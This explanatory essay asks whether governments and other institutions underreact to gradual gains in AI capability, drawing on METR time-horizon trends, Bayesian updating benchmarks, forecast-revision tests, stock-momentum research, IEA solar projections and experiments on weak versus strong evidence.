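# Do institutions underreact to gradual increases in AI capability?

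## What would count as underreacting to AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly improved in small steps. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, and each is usually somewhat better than its predecessor. At each step, governments, AI companies and AI safety organisations have to decide how much to change their beliefs and plans. They may change them too little or too late. When this happens regularly enough that an outsider could predict it, economists and psychologists call it underreaction.

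Institutions might respond differently to gradual progress than to a sudden change. A single release seldom justifies reopening a budget or a law, so officials who judge each release by itself can reasonably leave everything as it is each time, even as the total change becomes very large. One shock with the same total effect would have got their attention. But gradual progress also leaves more time to prepare, and every release is another chance to correct an old estimate. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and studying it requires a standard for how much an institution should have changed its views.

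### Small steps in the time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of progress called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent is a model with tools that let it work through a task in many steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does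 not mean that the model works for two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon may also be unable to do some two-hour jobs.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Among models from 2025, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, a more than fivefold increase. Each model's confidence interval overlaps with the next one's, so anyone who compared a model only with its predecessor could have attributed the difference to noise. But the interval for Sonnet 3.7 (32 to 106 minutes) lies wholly below the one for Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes). During this period, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was probably somewhat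 faster than the historical rate but had brought no very large jumps.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

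### The Bayesian benchmark

How far should a belief move when a new result comes in? Probability theory has an answer, known as Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The evidence enters through its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. To describe people who depart from the rule, researchers add an exponent, c:

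posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^c

When c equals 1, the formula gives the Bayesian benchmark. When c is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is and underreacts. When c is above 1, the person overreacts.

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) describes an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. The chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn is 97%, yet most people say 70% or 80%, which corresponds to a c of about 0.25 to 0.4. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip. In the many experiments of this type that Benjamin reviews, underreaction is far more common than overreaction, though its strength depends on the sample.

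Suppose a ministry assigns a 10% probability to the claim that AI will do most of the work of software engineers within five years. It then receives one piece of evidence a month for a year, each 1.3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first piece should raise the probability to 12.6%, a change few committees would discuss. But the twelve ratios multiply to about 23, so the probability should end the year at about 72%. The table compares this with a ministry that has a c of 0.5 and with one that dismisses every piece as too small to matter.

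| Response to each piece | Start | After 3 | After 6 | After 9 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (c = 1) | 10% | 20% | 35% | 54% | 72% |
| Half weight (c = 0.5) | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% | 35% |
| Ignores each piece as too small | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The ministry that gives half weight to the evidence always moves in the right direction, and its officials could point out that their belief has more than tripled. But after twelve months it has only reached the level it should have reached after six. The ministry that stays at 10% might still respond to evidence in other forms. If it had received a single report with a likelihood ratio of 23, it might have gone to 72% the same day. If gradual progress really is a special case, c would be lower for many small pieces of evidence than for one large piece of equal total strength.

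This form of the formula assumes that people give their starting belief its proper weight. Benjamin uses a more general model, due to the economist David Grether, in which the prior odds have their own exponent, d. An outside observer who assumes the wrong value of d can misjudge c. For example, a ministry might give half weight both to the year's evidence and to its own initial scepticism (c and d both 0.5), and consider all twelve pieces of evidence together. It would end at about 62%. An observer who assumed that d was 1 would calculate a c of 0.85 and conclude that the ministry had handled the evidence quite well, when in fact two large errors had partly cancelled each other out.

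The likelihood ratio of a real AI result is harder to determine. The multiplication in the example works only if the twelve pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given the truth or falsity of the claim. AI results often overlap, because several benchmarks test the same skill and several companies use the same methods. If the twelve pieces contained only as much information as four independent ones, the correct figure at the end of the year would be 24%, and a ministry that arrived at 35% would have overreacted. An impressive result can also carry no information about the claim. If a new model performs exactly as everyone expected, whether or not they believed the claim, the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and nobody needs to revise their estimate.

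The size of the step doesn't determine the ratio either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as the time they took humans rose from about 2 to 30 minutes, but got steadily harder after that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

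A more basic objection is that the benchmark tasks resemble ordinary work too little. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A large gap is not very surprising, because the projections and the internal measurements are based on different kinds of tasks. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Still, if Naam is right about the growth rate, a jump in the time horizon is strong evidence about software benchmarks but rather weak evidence about the automation of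 research or office work. An institution whose decisions depend on that automation should then respond less to METR's chart than its steepness suggests.

What change the evidence warrants depends on the claim in question, what the institution believed before, and how much of the news it had already expected. A charge of underreaction is hard to check unless it states all three.

### Predictable revisions

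If likelihood ratios are so hard to pin down, a test that doesn't need them would help. One candidate is to look at how a belief changes over time. In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried about a pattern that many people had noticed in themselves. They became more alarmed when a new model improved on the last, even though they had expected better models all along.

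Someone whose probabilities are sound should not expect them to rise or fall on average. If their probability for an event is 10% today, the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is, must also be 10%. If that average were 15%, they would already have reason to say 15% now. Carlsmith illustrates this with a forecast about a future model, GPT-6. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith fears that people asked today imagine the capable model only dimly, assume they would put the probability at 20% if it arrived, and so settle on 18% overall. When the model does arrive, as they thought likely, their probability jumps to 50%.

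It follows that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If someone with a credence of 10% had a 60% chance of moving to 20% or more, their average future credence would be at least 0.6 × 20% = 12%, which is more than today's 10%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives a good outcome a probability of 0.01%, and should see at most a 1% chance of ever raising that to 1%.

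Carlsmith applies the rule to his own record. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced systems would arrive by then at 65%. He was therefore implicitly about 92% confident that such systems, if they arrived, would not cause a catastrophe. He realized he did not expect to feel that confident when faced with a machine that surpassed people in science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He allows that new evidence might explain some of the change, but thinks it more likely that he had been wrong.

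Carlsmith argues that someone can keep revising in the same direction without being biased, because the rule restricts only the average change. The most likely change can be quite predictable, since people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Someone who is 99% sure of an election result and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the expected gain.

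His other example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, fits AI more closely. People in a boat think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, they give it a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%. They can expect this increase without having made an error. In the same way, a government that thinks advanced AI probable and disaster improbable may reasonably grow more worried for years as the technology arrives, and relax only later. The benchmark limits the size of the increase. If the boaters' estimate jumps to 50% when they see no sign, either they have learned something else or the original 8% was wrong.

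The same reasoning applies to the ministry in the earlier example. Its belief rose every month for a year, from 10% to 72%, without any bias. At the start, the ministry should have seen at most a 14% chance (10 divided by 72) that its belief would rise that high. An outsider who watched only this one belief would have some reason to suspect bias, but events with a one-in-seven chance happen often.

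Applying the rule too strictly could also cause underreaction. An official who once said 1% and now thinks 20% might lower the new figure because so large a change looks undisciplined. Carlsmith advises against this, since the old estimate may just have been too low, and writes "Best to just say oops". The pressure to stay consistent is probably stronger for an institution with a published position than for a single person.

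### The forecast revision test

A single run of revisions proves little, so a fair test needs many forecasts. Economists who study professional forecasters use a simple one. For each forecast they record the latest revision (the new forecast minus the old one) and the eventual error (the outcome minus the new forecast), and then estimate

error = a + b × revision

If forecasters take in news correctly, b is zero, because their last revision should not help predict the remaining error. A positive b indicates underreaction, since outcomes tend to fall beyond the revised forecast in the direction of the revision. If b is negative, forecasters have revised too much.

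In an invented example, a forecaster predicts in January that the time horizon at the end of the year will be 8 hours, raises the forecast to 16 in June, and the outcome is 32. Measured in doublings, which suit a quantity that grows exponentially, the revision was 1 and the remaining error was 1. A forecaster who does this regularly has a b of 1 and revises by half as much as the news warrants. With a b of 0.5, the revisions would be two thirds of the right size. The constant a measures a different fault. A forecaster who is always one doubling too low, whatever the news, has a positive a and a b of zero, because they are pessimistic about progress but respond to each piece of news by the right amount.

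The test is attractive because it does not require agreement about likelihood ratios, but it does require the same people to make numerical forecasts of the same quantity, for the same date, at least twice before the outcome is known. Panel averages are not enough, because when each member has seen a different part of the news, the average moves too slowly even if every member updates perfectly, and b is positive without any individual bias.

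Above all, the test requires many independent outcomes, and these are scarce in AI. Forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue, the time horizon and the date of human-level AI all depend largely on computing power, investment and the methods of a few leading companies. One unexpectedly good year makes nearly all of them look too low at once. If twenty forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they provide about as much evidence about average bias as two independent errors would. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that in January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and that within two months she thought this much too conservative. Many other forecasts from that month would have been wrong for the same reason, so counting them as well would make the case for underreaction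 look stronger without adding much evidence. Forecasters' record on AI therefore has to cover different periods, ideally including some in which progress was slower than expected.

### Beliefs, plans and three kinds of delay

Governments and companies rarely publish a probability for an event, and even more rarely update it publicly. Outsiders can usually see only what they do, such as whether they pass a law, fund a program or create a team, and these actions are a poor guide to what they believe. Plans are hard to change and tend to change in large steps, so a ministry whose estimate rises a little every month can reasonably do nothing for a while and then a great deal at once. It may also have good reason to wait for better information. Conversely, officials may announce an initiative because the public expects one, even though their own estimates have not changed.

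It helps to divide an institution's delay in responding into three lags, as economists do with monetary and fiscal policy. The recognition lag is the time until the institution sees that circumstances have changed. The decision lag is the time it then takes to choose a response, and the implementation lag is the time from that choice until the response has an effect.

Suppose the ministry can adopt a safeguard that costs a quarter of the loss it would prevent if the claim about software engineers came true. Leaving aside any value in waiting, adopting it makes sense once the claim's probability passes 25%. A ministry that updates correctly passes that threshold in the fifth month, one with a c of 0.5 passes it in the ninth, and one that ignores small pieces of evidence never does. If consultation and a vote take six months and implementation takes another year, the ministry that updates correctly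 has its protection in month 23 and the one with a c of 0.5 has it in month 27. Critics may blame the second ministry's entire delay of more than two years on a failure to take AI seriously, but mistaken beliefs account for only four months of it.

Only the recognition lag is directly a failure of updating, and part of it may be unavoidable, because the evidence has to exist before anyone can respond to it. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, it does not test every model, and it may publish results long after it starts measuring. The other two lags come from procedures, which may be wasteful or may exist for good reasons, such as giving affected parties a hearing.

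When growth is exponential, even a purely procedural delay matters a great deal. In the eighteen months the ministry takes to decide on and implement a measure, a time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about sevenfold, and one that doubles every 131 days grows about eighteenfold. Officials who know how slow their procedures are can plan for the capability they expect on the day the measure takes effect. If they plan for the capability on the day they vote, the measure will be out of date when it takes effect, even if they judged current capability accurately.

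## Do investors and professional forecasters react too little to gradual news?

Share prices are a good test of this idea because they reflect investors' collective estimate of a company's value every trading day. If investors underreact to news, the price should keep moving in the same direction afterwards. Shares that did better than others over the past three to twelve months do tend to keep doing better for a while, a pattern economists call momentum. But momentum alone doesn't show whether investors underreact to gradual news in particular.

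### Momentum after gradual and sudden news

*Frog in the Pan* (Da, Gurun and Warachka, 2014) tests whether investors react too little to gradual news. The title refers to the story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in a pan that heats up slowly. The paper's hypothesis is that investors have limited attention and put off dealing with any piece of news below a certain size. For example, two companies' shares might each gain 40% in a year, one mostly on a handful of days and the other a little on most days. If investors took in only part of the good news behind the small gains, the second company's share price should still be too low.

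To tell such companies apart, Da and colleagues count days. Their measure of information discreteness, ID, is

ID = sign of the past year's return × (share of days with a fall − share of days with a rise)

The sign is +1 for a share that gained over the year and −1 for one that lost. A share that rose every day has an ID of −1. One that gained through a few jumps but fell on most days has an ID above zero. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary shares that start and end a 250-day period at the same prices. The smooth one rises on 142 days and falls on 108, giving an ID of −0.136, while the jumpy one rises on 116 and falls on 134, giving an ID of 0.072. The measure ignores the size of each day's move, but a version that gave small moves extra weight produced somewhat stronger results.

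Da and colleagues applied the measure to American shares from 1927 to 2007. Every month they dropped shares that cost less than $5 and sorted the rest into five groups by their return over the past year, excluding the latest month. They then divided each group into five by ID and calculated what an investor would have earned at each level of ID by buying past winners and selling past losers.

| News during the past year | Past winners, next 6 months | Past losers, next 6 months | Momentum, 6 months | Momentum, 3 years |
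|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most continuous fifth | 9.56% | 3.62% | 5.94% | 5.39% |
| Most discrete fifth | 7.53% | 9.60% | −2.07% | −8.48% |

The shares in both rows had similar returns over the previous year, but their momentum over the next six months differed by 8 percentage points. From 1980 on, momentum was 9.10% after gradual price moves and 2.36% after sudden ones. About three quarters of the gap in the long sample comes from the losers. Shares that had fallen gradually earned 3.6% over the next six months, while shares that had fallen about as far in a few large drops earned 9.6%. Investors seem to have been especially slow to take in gradual bad news.

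After continuous information, the extra profits came in over about eight months, and the winners were still ahead over three years. This is what we would expect if prices were only catching up with old news. Momentum could also arise if a run of gains attracted buyers who pushed prices above what the companies were worth, but then the winners would eventually fall back.

After discrete information, however, past winners trailed past losers by 8.5% over three years, which suggests that investors had overreacted to the dramatic news. Part of the 8-point gap therefore comes from this overreaction, so the 5.9% is the better estimate of underreaction to gradual news. That is a fairly modest error for shares whose prices had moved a great deal in the year before.

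Other evidence supports the idea that attention is responsible. Companies with discrete information had more trading, press articles and press releases. Professional analysts made larger forecast errors after continuous information. These errors count against a rival explanation, that prices adjust slowly because shareholders like to sell shares that have gained value and hate to sell shares that have lost it. Analysts who only publish forecasts have no such gains or losses.

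Investors appear to underreact less to gradual news about companies that get more media coverage. From 1992 on, the momentum gap between continuous and discrete information was 5.89 points for companies with at most three news articles a quarter and 3.75 points for those with four or more. This difference could be due to chance, although it becomes statistically significant after an adjustment for standard risk factors. Journalists also choose which companies to write about, so the difference may partly reflect other characteristics of those companies. The contrast was clearer for analyst coverage, with a gap of 6.83 points for companies followed by few analysts and 3.41 points for those followed by many.

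The result also holds outside the United States. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *What Explains Momentum?*, compared ID with the measures that researchers had used to support rival explanations, in 22 developed and 27 emerging markets. ID consistently explained momentum best, and momentum again did not reverse in the long run. They found no support for one of the rivals, anchoring, which is the idea that investors compare a price with its 52-week high and hesitate to move far from it.

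Good news for a carmaker is usually good news for the firm that makes its brakes, but the brake maker's share price often responds late. Ali and Hirshleifer (2018), in *Shared Analyst Coverage*, linked companies that the same analysts follow, and found that trading on these links earned 1.68% a month more than standard risk factors would explain. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A frog in every pan*, found that investors quickly priced in news from a linked company when it came in large pieces, but consistently underreacted when news with the same total effect came continuously. This held for many kinds of link between companies. Most institutions that follow AI are in a similar position to the brake maker's investors, since they have to work out what somebody else's progress means for them.

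### Earnings drift and the profit from correcting it

The best-known case of underreaction in finance involves sudden news. For decades, when a company announced earnings above or below expectations, its share price moved that day and then drifted further in the same direction for weeks or months. Anyone who understood the announcement could still profit by trading the next day.

This opportunity has largely disappeared. In *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, Martineau compared announced earnings with the median analyst forecast for announcements from 1984 to 2019 and followed prices for 60 trading days. For all but the smallest companies, the earnings surprise has not predicted later returns since 2006. For microcaps, which are companies smaller than four fifths of those on the New York Stock Exchange, the drift lasted until about 2016. Between the late 1980s and the late 2010s,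 investors' announcement-day response to a surprise of a given size became six times as strong for larger companies and three times as strong for microcaps.

In 2025, two papers reported that the drift still existed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes how the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam reran one of the analyses in reply. With all shares in the sample, the drift had a t-statistic of 2.18, just above the usual threshold of 2 for statistical significance. Without microcaps, which make up about 3% of the market's value, the t-statistic fell to 1.43. The remaining drift therefore seems to be mostly in microcaps, which are hard to trade.

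The timing suggests that traders removed the drift by profiting from it. American exchanges switched from fractional to decimal prices in 2001, which made small mispricings easier to exploit, and high-frequency trading grew after a 2005 rule change. The drift vanished first among large companies, whose shares are cheap to trade, and lasted longest among small ones.

Underreaction to gradual news may be harder to remove than underreaction to earnings surprises. Earnings drift was disappearing between 1992 and 2007, but Da and colleagues found no decline over those years in the profits from momentum after continuous information. An earnings surprise has a date and a size, so a computer can trade on it at once. News that accumulates over a year has no such date, so a trader must notice that it has accumulated before profiting from it.

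### How slow news can lead to overreaction

People who try to exploit underreaction can also go too far. Hong and Stein (1999) modeled this in *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*. Their model has two kinds of trader, each of whom uses only part of the available information. "Newswatchers" study companies but ignore share prices. They are divided into groups of equal size, and each piece of news is divided into as many parts as there are groups. Each group starts with a different part and learns one more each period, until every group has the whole piece of news.

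With four groups and a piece of news worth $12 a share, the price rises by $3 in each of four periods. It is too low until the last period and never too high. If the newswatchers also looked at the price, they could infer what the other groups knew, and the price would rise by the full $12 immediately.

The model also includes "momentum traders", who look only at the latest price change. They take a rise as a sign of good news that the price does not yet fully reflect, so they buy. At first this speeds up the adjustment. But their purchases also raise the price, and later momentum traders cannot tell whether a rise came from news or from earlier momentum traders. They buy too, and the price goes past its proper level before eventually falling back. Early buyers make money and late buyers lose it, but the strategy is profitable on average, so traders keep using it.

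Hong and Stein point to older findings that fit the second half of this story, such as the tendency of shares with the worst returns over five years to do well over the next five. The evidence on gradual news fits only the first half, since momentum after continuous information did not reverse. Goyal and colleagues also found no evidence outside the United States that the number of analysts following a company, a common measure of how fast news spreads, explains momentum. Even if the model does not explain share prices, it shows that slow news can produce an overreaction when people respond to each other's actions without seeing the evidence behind them.

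### When each forecaster overreacts and the average underreacts

Economists have to infer investors' beliefs from prices, but professional forecasters publish theirs and revise their forecasts of the same quantity each quarter. Economists can therefore use the forecast revision test, which checks whether the latest revision predicts the remaining error.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, applied the test to the consensus, the average forecast of a panel. For American inflation the coefficient was 1.2, so the consensus moved less than half as much as the panel's combined information warranted. Across 13 economic variables the average coefficient was close to 0.7, so the consensus moved about 60% as much as warranted.

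Anchoring may be one cause. In 2009 Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe reported that consensus forecasts of monthly American economic statistics stayed too close to the previous months' figures. Bond yields responded only to the part of each surprise that could not be predicted from this anchoring, so bond traders apparently allowed for it. Jeff Fuhrer found that individual participants in American and European surveys revised their forecasts too little in response to news, and seemed to anchor on the long-run average or some other prominent figure.

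Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that the typical forecaster revised too much, even though the average forecast moved too little. They used 22 series of forecasts from two American panels, each with about 40 forecasters. For the consensus, the coefficient was positive in 17 series, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko would have expected. But when they compared each forecaster's errors with that forecaster's own revisions, the coefficient was negative in 14 of the 22. For nominal GDP, it was 0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals.

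An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose inflation will be 2 points higher than everyone on a panel expects. Each forecaster sees a different private indicator, so noisy that a careful person should move their forecast only a quarter of the way towards it. The noise cancels out across the panel, so the indicators average 2 points above expectations.

- If all forecasters update correctly, the consensus rises by 0.5 points and is still 1.5 points too low.
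- If they all overreact by half, they move 37.5% of the way. The consensus then rises by 0.75 points and is still 1.25 points too low.

In the second case, the error has the same sign as the revision, so the consensus underreacts, even though each forecaster revises too much. On average, only two thirds of an individual's revision turns out to be justified, so the coefficient for individuals would be about −0.33. The consensus moves too little because the forecasters together know far more than any one of them. If forty forecasters had pooled their indicators before forecasting, they would have been right to raise the forecast by almost 1.9 points.

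The finding that individuals overreact is less certain than the finding about the consensus. Even in Bordalo and colleagues' data, individuals underreacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. Fuhrer's results suggest underreaction more generally, although they come partly from a survey that Bordalo and colleagues also used. In *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, Hajdini and Kurmann (2024) note that whether the individual estimates show overreaction or underreaction depends on how researchers treat extreme forecasts and which years they include.

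Their main point is that predictable errors need not be mistakes. In the early 1970s the Mexican government held the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar, but traders allowed for a possible fall and priced contracts for future pesos below that rate. They looked wrong until 1976, when Mexico let the peso float and it lost almost half its value. Similarly, forecasters who honestly give some probability to a slowdown in AI will look biased for as long as the slowdown doesn't come. The choice of period matters for economic forecasts too. Hajdini and Kurmann's coefficient for consensus inflation forecasts is 1.01 for 1970 to 2019, but only 0.11, and no longer statistically significant, when the data start in 1983.

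Forecasts can also pass the revision test and still be too high or too low on average. American interest rates fell for decades, and forecasters only partly adjusted to this trend. From 1992 to 2016, the consensus forecast of the ten-year government bond yield was too high by about half a percentage point on average, yet its revision coefficient was near zero (−0.02).

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

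Solar power also grew much faster than projected by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and that year's edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed it growing to 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had about 1,400 GW by the end of 2023. The IEA's figures implied growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth was about 34%. In 2010 the agency's central scenario had capacity reaching 180 GW in 2024, and the world got there around the start of 2015.

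Through much of the 2010s, the IEA raised its figures as new data came in, but its central scenarios kept projecting that yearly installations would stay roughly flat or grow slowly. Each edition therefore started from up-to-date figures but still projected too little growth. An analyst who compared only neighbouring editions would have seen the IEA responding to the evidence.

The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they were not forecasts. The central scenario showed governments what would follow from the policies they had already adopted or announced, so that they could judge the result. This defence is partly fair, because governments did adopt stronger policies later, and that doesn't make a projection based on the earlier policies wrong. But solar panels also became far cheaper than the scenarios assumed, and even a conditional scenario needs realistic assumptions about costs. And if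 governments repeatedly strengthen their policies, readers can predict that a scenario without further policies will be too low. Many investors and officials used the central scenario as a forecast anyway, for lack of a better one.

Solar power is still only one technology, and people cite it because the forecasts were so far off. The yearly errors also largely share one cause, the unexpected fall in costs.

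### Institutions without a market price

Governments and safety organisations have limited attention too, but nobody earns money by correcting them. If a regulator underestimates AI systems, an outsider who knows better can write a report, but cannot move the regulator's estimate by trading against it. The closest comparison among companies is microcaps, where correction was costly and earnings drift persisted about ten years longer. Public bodies' errors probably last longer than the stock market's, though the size of those errors cannot be estimated from share prices. Investors also have a reason to act on small changes in value that a ministry may sensibly ignore.

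The findings on consensus forecasts may apply more directly to institutions. An official position is often a compromise between departments or experts who have each seen part of the evidence, so it can change too little even when each person updates properly or overreacts to the latest model. Telling these people to take AI more seriously would then make their individual judgements worse. It would help more for them to share what they know before settling on a common estimate.

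Hong and Stein's model suggests that governments that act late on AI could overreact, even though the first to act would have moved too slowly. Governments without their own evidence may watch what other governments do. If one country passes an AI law and others infer that it has seen something alarming, later laws may respond mainly to the earlier ones.

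## When do people update too little, and when too much?

In the urn experiments that Benjamin reviewed, people usually changed their beliefs too little, but most of those experiments used fairly strong evidence. The finding may not apply to gradual progress in AI, because people tend to overreact to weak evidence, and the release of one slightly better model is usually weak evidence about anything important. If officials overreacted to every release, a long series of small steps would alarm them more than a single shock, contrary to the idea that institutions underreact to gradual progress.

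### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, attribute both errors to people usually knowing which way news should move their beliefs, but not how far. Someone with no idea how much an opinion poll should count would raise their estimate of a candidate's chances by the same medium amount after every favourable poll, which is too much for an unreliable poll and too little for a very reliable one. Most people have a rough idea of how much a poll should count, but they know it is rough, so they adjust it towards what is typical and, on average, still make both errors.

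The model measures the strength of evidence, S, by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. On average, people act as if the strength were

perceived strength = k × S^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the less people distinguish between weak and strong evidence.

The researchers first tested the model on 500 people online. A computer picked one of two decks at random, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and showed each participant a single card from it. Participants then estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so it was easy to see which deck a card favored but hard to calculate the exact probability. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two thirds as strong. Overreaction turned into underreaction when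 about 64% of a deck's cards belonged to its main suit, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Earlier experiments with a single card or chip of this kind had never gone below 60%, which explains why they found so little overreaction. When the card was completely uninformative, 96% of those who saw it answered exactly 50%, so participants weren't changing their estimates just because they felt obliged to. In a second experiment with 500 people, which also varied the starting probability, overreaction turned into underreaction at 68%.

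The ministry that starts at 10% receives a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 every month. If it updated according to the estimates from the first experiment (k = 0.88, β = 0.76), it would treat each piece as if the ratio were 1.37 and end the year at 84%, when the correct figure is 72%. If all the evidence came in one report with a likelihood ratio of 23, the ministry would reach only 48%. So if officials handled news about AI as these participants handled cards, they would overreact to gradual progress and underreact to a shock.

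Card decks are artificial, so in a third experiment Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each basket or miss in an invented game. They compared the answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. A basket matters little early on and a great deal near the end. Fans gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the proper weight and events in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of it.

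Betting and financial markets show the same pattern. Nobody knows the correct probability halfway through a real match, so the evidence comes from a test that doesn't require it. When Bayesians change their beliefs, they should become more certain on average, because they are learning something. If p is the probability and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), then the expected movement, which is the sum of squared changes in p, must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. A probability that rises from 50% to 53% and returns to 50% has a movement of 0.0018 with no fall in uncertainty. If movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average, the market is overreacting.

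In bets on about 260,000 matches in five sports, prices moved too much early in the match and too little towards the end. From 1996 to 2018, prices of options on the S&P 500 share index, which amount to bets on its future value, moved too much until about ten days before the options expired and too little after that. This evidence is less direct than the experiments, because the researchers used the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and other errors can also make prices move too much. But it does show that the pattern persists when money is at stake. Practice seems to help, as participants in the card experiments made smaller errors in later rounds. People who follow AI for a living may therefore judge the strength of a result better than the public does.

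### Detecting a change of regime

Officials sometimes need to know whether AI progress has sped up, rather than how good the latest model is. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this kind of judgment using two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. A computer draws balls from the red urn but may switch to the blue one before any draw, and it never switches back. After each ball, participants estimate the probability that the switch has happened. They know how different the two urns are, which determines how precise the signals are. They also know how likely a switch is before each draw, which determines how stable the environment is.

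Massey and Wu expected people to pay too much attention to the balls and too little to the system that produces them, which they called system neglect. Someone who reacts to a blue ball in much the same way in every environment will react too little where blue balls are informative and switches are common, and too much where blue balls mean little and switches are rare. In three experiments, underreaction was most common in unstable environments with precise signals, and overreaction in stable environments with noisy ones. The hypothesis predicts only where underreaction will be more common, so it would be consistent with underreaction in every environment, or with overreaction in every environment.

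Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner. The probability of a switch before each draw ranged from 1% to 10%, but participants acted as if it ranged only from 3.7% to 6.5%. They also treated a sixfold difference in how strongly a ball should shift the odds as a 1.76-fold difference. If the first ball is blue, for example, the correct probability of a switch is 1.5% in the most stable and noisy environment and 50% in the least stable and most precise one. The participants' average distortions would turn these into about 7% and 20%.

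The scans linked the two kinds of neglect to different brain networks, and participants who neglected the precision of the signals were not especially prone to neglecting instability. An analyst could therefore be good at judging benchmarks and still forget how fast the field changes. The journal's assessment notes that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, participants may have drifted towards the average settings of the experiment.

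It isn't obvious which environment AI resembles. METR's estimates suggest that the growth rate has changed since 2023, so the environment looks unstable, but a single benchmark result is a noisy signal. The whole record is much more precise than any one result, so system neglect more clearly predicts underreaction to it. Massey and Wu built their hypothesis on a finding by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. Suppose a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails. People find 4 heads in 5 flips more convincing evidence of a heads bias than 32 heads in 60, but the longer record favours that bias by about 30 to 1 and the shorter one by only 13 to 1. A long series of small improvements in AI is similar to the longer record, with its slight lean towards heads.

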